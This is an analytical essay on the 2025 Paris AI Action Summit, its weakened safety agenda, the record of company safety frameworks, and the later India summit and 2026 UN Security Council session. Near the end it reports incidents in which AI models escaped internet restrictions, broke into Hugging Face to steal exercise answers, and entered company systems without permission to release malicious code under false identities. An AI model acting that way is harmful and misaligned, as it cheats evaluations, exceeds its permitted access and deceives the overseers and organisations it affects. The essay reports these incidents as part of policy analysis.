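Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, attended the summit and called it a "missed opportunity". In a statement that Anthropic published, he thanked the French government for bringing people together and listed three priorities for the next summit: keeping democracies ahead of authoritarian states, the security risks of advanced AI, and its effect on the economy. He thought time was short because he expected AI systems to amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030.

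Vance would probably have objected little to the first item. It also suits Anthropic, since tighter control of the chip trade would hold back its Chinese rivals. On safety, Amodei wanted governments to enforce the transparency of companies' safety plans and to help measure whether models could assist with cyberattacks or weapons, or act dangerously on their own. The signatories of the Paris statement did not agree to do either.

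Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. Before the summit he was hopeful about the hosts, telling AFP, in a report carried by The News International, that France had been "a wonderful champion of international collaboration". Afterwards he complained that Paris had "guillotined" the process begun at Bletchley, and a column in the Deccan Herald quotes him calling ambiguous pledges a step backwards. That last criticism is fair as a comparison of the Bletchley and Paris texts, both of which France signed.

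European think-tank analysts disagreed about how harshly to criticise the summit. In *The Paris Summit*, a commentary for the European Policy Centre in Brussels, Torchio (2025) found no substantial commitments to safety in the declaration, but called Macron's wish for a broader agenda commendable and wanted Europe to stay in the summit series. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher writing for RUSI, was much harsher, saying the organisers had "not so much deprioritised as excised" discussion of risk. He also admitted that he and others had underestimated how fast political priorities were changing.

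### What became of the earlier work

The organisers had scheduled the *International AI Safety Report* for discussion, and on 31 January Bello (2025), who followed the summits for Tegmark's institute, still expected a presentation in Paris. People who were there describe a smaller event. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote for RUSI that the discussion took place in a back room, and on social media that it was in a little hotel room offsite. *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*, in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, also places it in a back room. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, called it one of many side events. None of these accounts puts the report on the main stage. CSIS adds that Bengio was "omnipresent" at the side events, so delegates could hear about the report if they wanted to, though heads of government could attend the summit without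 doing so.

The companies' record was better than the summit's. Wildeford welcomed new safety frameworks from Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI, which the companies had released in time for Paris, as promised in Seoul. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed three of them in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*. Microsoft promised to hold back any model that could do several days of general human work by itself until safeguards were in place. Amazon's framework covered security in detail but was vague about catastrophic risks. xAI's draft named five benchmarks it would use, but not yet the scores that would trigger precautions, and the company admitted that its plans for loss of control were unfinished.

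Mistral AI, which Macron promoted throughout the summit, had made the same promise in Seoul and published nothing. Wildeford was more worried that nobody seemed to care. A voluntary commitment works only if somebody shames the companies that break it, and an international summit with the press present was a good place to do that.

The summit did not use the opportunity. According to CSIS, none of the companies presented its framework at the event, and they showed new products instead. Ó hÉigeartaigh reports that some did present their frameworks that week, but at sessions the participants had hastily organised in hotels around Paris. In the other RUSI commentary, Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet say the official programme excluded any follow-up from the companies. The hosts therefore dropped their own planned review of existing commitments.

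*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) finds that nine months later, eight of the twenty companies that had by then signed the Seoul commitments had still published no framework, including all three Chinese signatories. Every signatory had promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below certain thresholds, but without a framework, outsiders cannot know what a company's thresholds are. A public review in Paris might not have persuaded the Chinese companies to publish, but it would at least have raised the question with Mistral in front of the French president.

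Governments also had unfinished work. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that states had agreed in Seoul to define risk thresholds and suitable responses to each as a next step. The Paris statement contains no thresholds.

Loss of control was almost absent from the main venue. Campos and Touzet describe banners in the main hall of the Grand Palais promoting "AI Science, not Science Fiction". The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who gave the opening keynote, used nearly the same words in an interview for Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights A Shifting Policy Landscape* (2025). But CSIS reports that some of the roughly 100 side events dealt specifically with losing control of frontier models. "Excised" is accurate for the declaration and nearly so for the main stage, but too strong for the week as a whole.

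Ó hÉigeartaigh and Torchio both partly blame Washington. *The Times* had reported during the summit that the Americans insisted that the text leave out existential risk, environmental harm and the United Nations. That report doesn't fit the final statement very well, because its signatories discussed both AI's energy use and a UN scientific panel. If the Americans made all three demands, the hosts met only the one about existential risk, which Bouverot had already called science fiction. Transformer's *Leaked* reproduces a draft dated 30 January, ten days after Trump took office, and the newsletter later found the final text identical to it. American pressure could have come that early, but the French had their own reasons to leave out existential risk.

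### Why some advocates welcomed the refusals

Tegmark's institute had urged countries not to sign the summit statement, and Wildeford wrote that he was glad the United States and Britain stayed out. He thought the text dwelt on platitudes about inclusivity and ignored the risks of misuse and loss of control that the same governments had recognised at Bletchley. Mowshowitz went further and called the statement actively harmful. A weak text can do harm if later hosts use its wording as a starting point, or if governments cite their signatures as proof that they have dealt with the problem.

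MacCarthy (2025), an opponent of the safety movement, agreed in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* that the two countries could have "cemented the marginalization of speculative AI risks" by signing, and regretted that they had not.

The advocates were less sure that either government shared their reasons. Mowshowitz agreed with the British explanation but thought the Americans had helped to weaken the text and then rejected it over its language on diversity. Connor Axiotes, whom he quotes, did not know how happy to be, since neither country seemed to be taking a stand for safety. Ó hÉigeartaigh joked that Britain's only coherent policy was to avoid annoying the Americans. Campos and Touzet were more hopeful. They read the British refusal as a sign that Britain was willing to defend the work begun at Bletchley, and proposed that Britain and the EU form an "AI risk management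 bloc".

Staying out had a drawback, because the countries that had agreed at Bletchley in 2023 that advanced AI was dangerous no longer all backed a single document, and no stronger text took its place. Wildeford listed Israel, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the Philippines as other Bletchley signatories that had not signed in Paris. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that several such countries had refused, though a missing signature may only mean that a government sent nobody with authority to sign.

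### The case for the wider agenda

MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, objected to the term "AI safety". He traced the problem to 2023, when Tegmark's institute called for a pause in giant AI experiments and hundreds of prominent people signed a statement comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war as an extinction risk. In his account, politicians were embarrassed to endorse these fears but afraid to dismiss them, so they settled on "AI safety", a phrase that could cover ordinary security problems and also placate people who expected catastrophe. He thought the extinction fears had since distracted attention from dangers he considered real: amateurs developing chemical or biological weapons, disinformation, and powerful new cyberattacks.

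MacCarthy's disagreement with the safety community is narrower than his title suggests. He wanted public institutes to keep testing advanced models, and he praised the joint British and American evaluations of OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Amodei and Wildeford wanted the same tests, but they disagreed with MacCarthy about loss of control, which he considered far-fetched. He welcomed the hosts' decision to drop that concern, but the weak point in his argument is that they also dropped the dangers he takes seriously. The signatories mentioned information integrity but left out weapons, cyberattacks and extinction.

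Other defenders had different harms in mind. Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, a comment from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, welcomed the move away from existential threats towards human rights, sustainability and the future of work. The economist Daron Acemoglu (2025), who took part, wrote that the chance to discuss what people want from AI was "like a breath of fresh air". Müller and Spielkamp, in *AI Action Summit in Paris*, a comment from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, thought that AI's own sustainability had become an issue in international politics and would remain one. Axios reported that Christy Hoffman, a trade union leader, used her place on the programme to warn that AI would probably displace many millions of workers within five years.

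The wider agenda also brought in more countries. According to CSIS, Britain had capped Bletchley at about 100 people representing 30 countries, while France received more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries. This was a real gain for governments that had never taken part in such a meeting. The longer list of signatories is weaker evidence of a gain, because a text that commits its signatories to very little is easy to sign.

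Some of the people who might have gained most from the new priorities were dissatisfied with the results. A contributor to New America's *An Inside Look into the Paris AI Summit* concluded that the summit had missed the chance to address the global inequalities that AI adds to. Tasioulas and his colleagues welcomed the change of subject but also felt that an opportunity had been missed, because the democracies had failed to agree on regulation. Ó hÉigeartaigh noticed that discussion of present-day harms was muted too. Dropping extreme risks did not by itself make room for other concerns, since investment took up much of the discussion.

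The hosts did not have to choose between openness and safety. Rob Reich, a Stanford political scientist, called the launch of ROOST, a collection of free, open-source safety tools, the summit's bright spot because it combined the two. He also argued that DeepSeek's success disproved the suspicion, shared by Vance and France's AI commission, that safety advocacy merely protects large companies. His argument has some force against the claim that safety demands had locked out newcomers, but it does not establish why any particular company asked for rules.

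### Whether the change of mood would last

Wildeford did not expect the mood in Paris to last. He wrote that the consensus about AI had been different each year from 2022 to 2025, and he expected it to be "quite different" again in 2026. He compared these shifts to those during COVID, when people first dismissed the threat and then predicted that society would change for ever. Ó hÉigeartaigh suggested that a major security incident involving a powerful future model could trigger another shift.

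The first developments seemed to go the other way. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute within days of the summit, which Reich saw as part of the same demotion of safety. MacCarthy thought the new name only brought the institute's image into line with its work. The government said the institute would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and announced an agreement with Anthropic at the same time. That focus supports MacCarthy's view as far as misuse is concerned. The list he quotes omits loss of control, although the minister responsible, Peter Kyle, had said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic".

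The French hosts were following a trend that began before the Bletchley summit. Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, analysed 14 texts by leading AI executives from 2017 to 2025 and found that excessive faith in technology generally increased after the launch of ChatGPT, while opinions polarised. The sample is small and the coding depends on one researcher's reading. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026), a memo written before Paris, warned that competing initiatives could make the summits' focus drift. It recommended changes to how governments chose hosts and set agendas, which would have made the series less dependent on each host's interests.

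India held the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026, with "People, Planet and Progress" as its themes and more than 300 exhibitors at an accompanying fair. One of its seven working groups dealt with safe and trusted AI. Wildeford had guessed that India would repeat the French approach, and it mostly did, but his larger forecast still looked wrong at that point. Bengio's panel published a second edition of its report, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), shortly before the summit, but the United States withheld its support. The series continued, with Switzerland due to host in 2027, even though some European officials had told CSIS after Paris that they were considering asking for no more summits.

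The kind of incident Ó hÉigeartaigh had described later happened. In *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, recounts that between 9 and 13 July 2026 OpenAI models bypassed the protections meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into the Hugging Face platform to steal the answers to an exercise they had been set. In a second series of incidents, versions of Anthropic's Claude entered a company's systems without permission and tried to release malicious code under false identities. Barrot concluded that models could act outside the limits their designers had set and then posed a very real threat. Bouverot had said in early 2025 that there was no evidence of such a risk.

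These incidents count heavily against her judgement, though they are far less serious than people permanently losing control. They are also a problem for the Seoul approach. Barrot points out that both companies had already promised to make their models more secure, so a better review of voluntary promises in Paris might not have prevented them.

France held the presidency of the UN Security Council in September 2026 and called a session on AI for the 23rd. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Bengio spoke there as co-chair of the UN's scientific panel and named loss of control as one of three major threats. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he also called for licensing of frontier AI. Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could accept, starting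 with a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Sam Altman of OpenAI, who had told Axios in Paris that people were "really excited", now said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they could keep them safe.

Barrot, who chaired the meeting, said that the development of AI's abilities had to keep pace with people's capacity to understand and control the risks. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (Shang and Tan, 2026) reports that Britain's foreign secretary wanted safety and transparency from AI companies, and that China's ambassador asked for equal weight on development and security. Wildeford's forecast had therefore come true for the French government, nineteen months after its summit, but not for Washington. Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, told the Council that rapid progress at the frontier was no reason to pause, and The News International's *UN security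 council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reports that the Americans rejected international controls.
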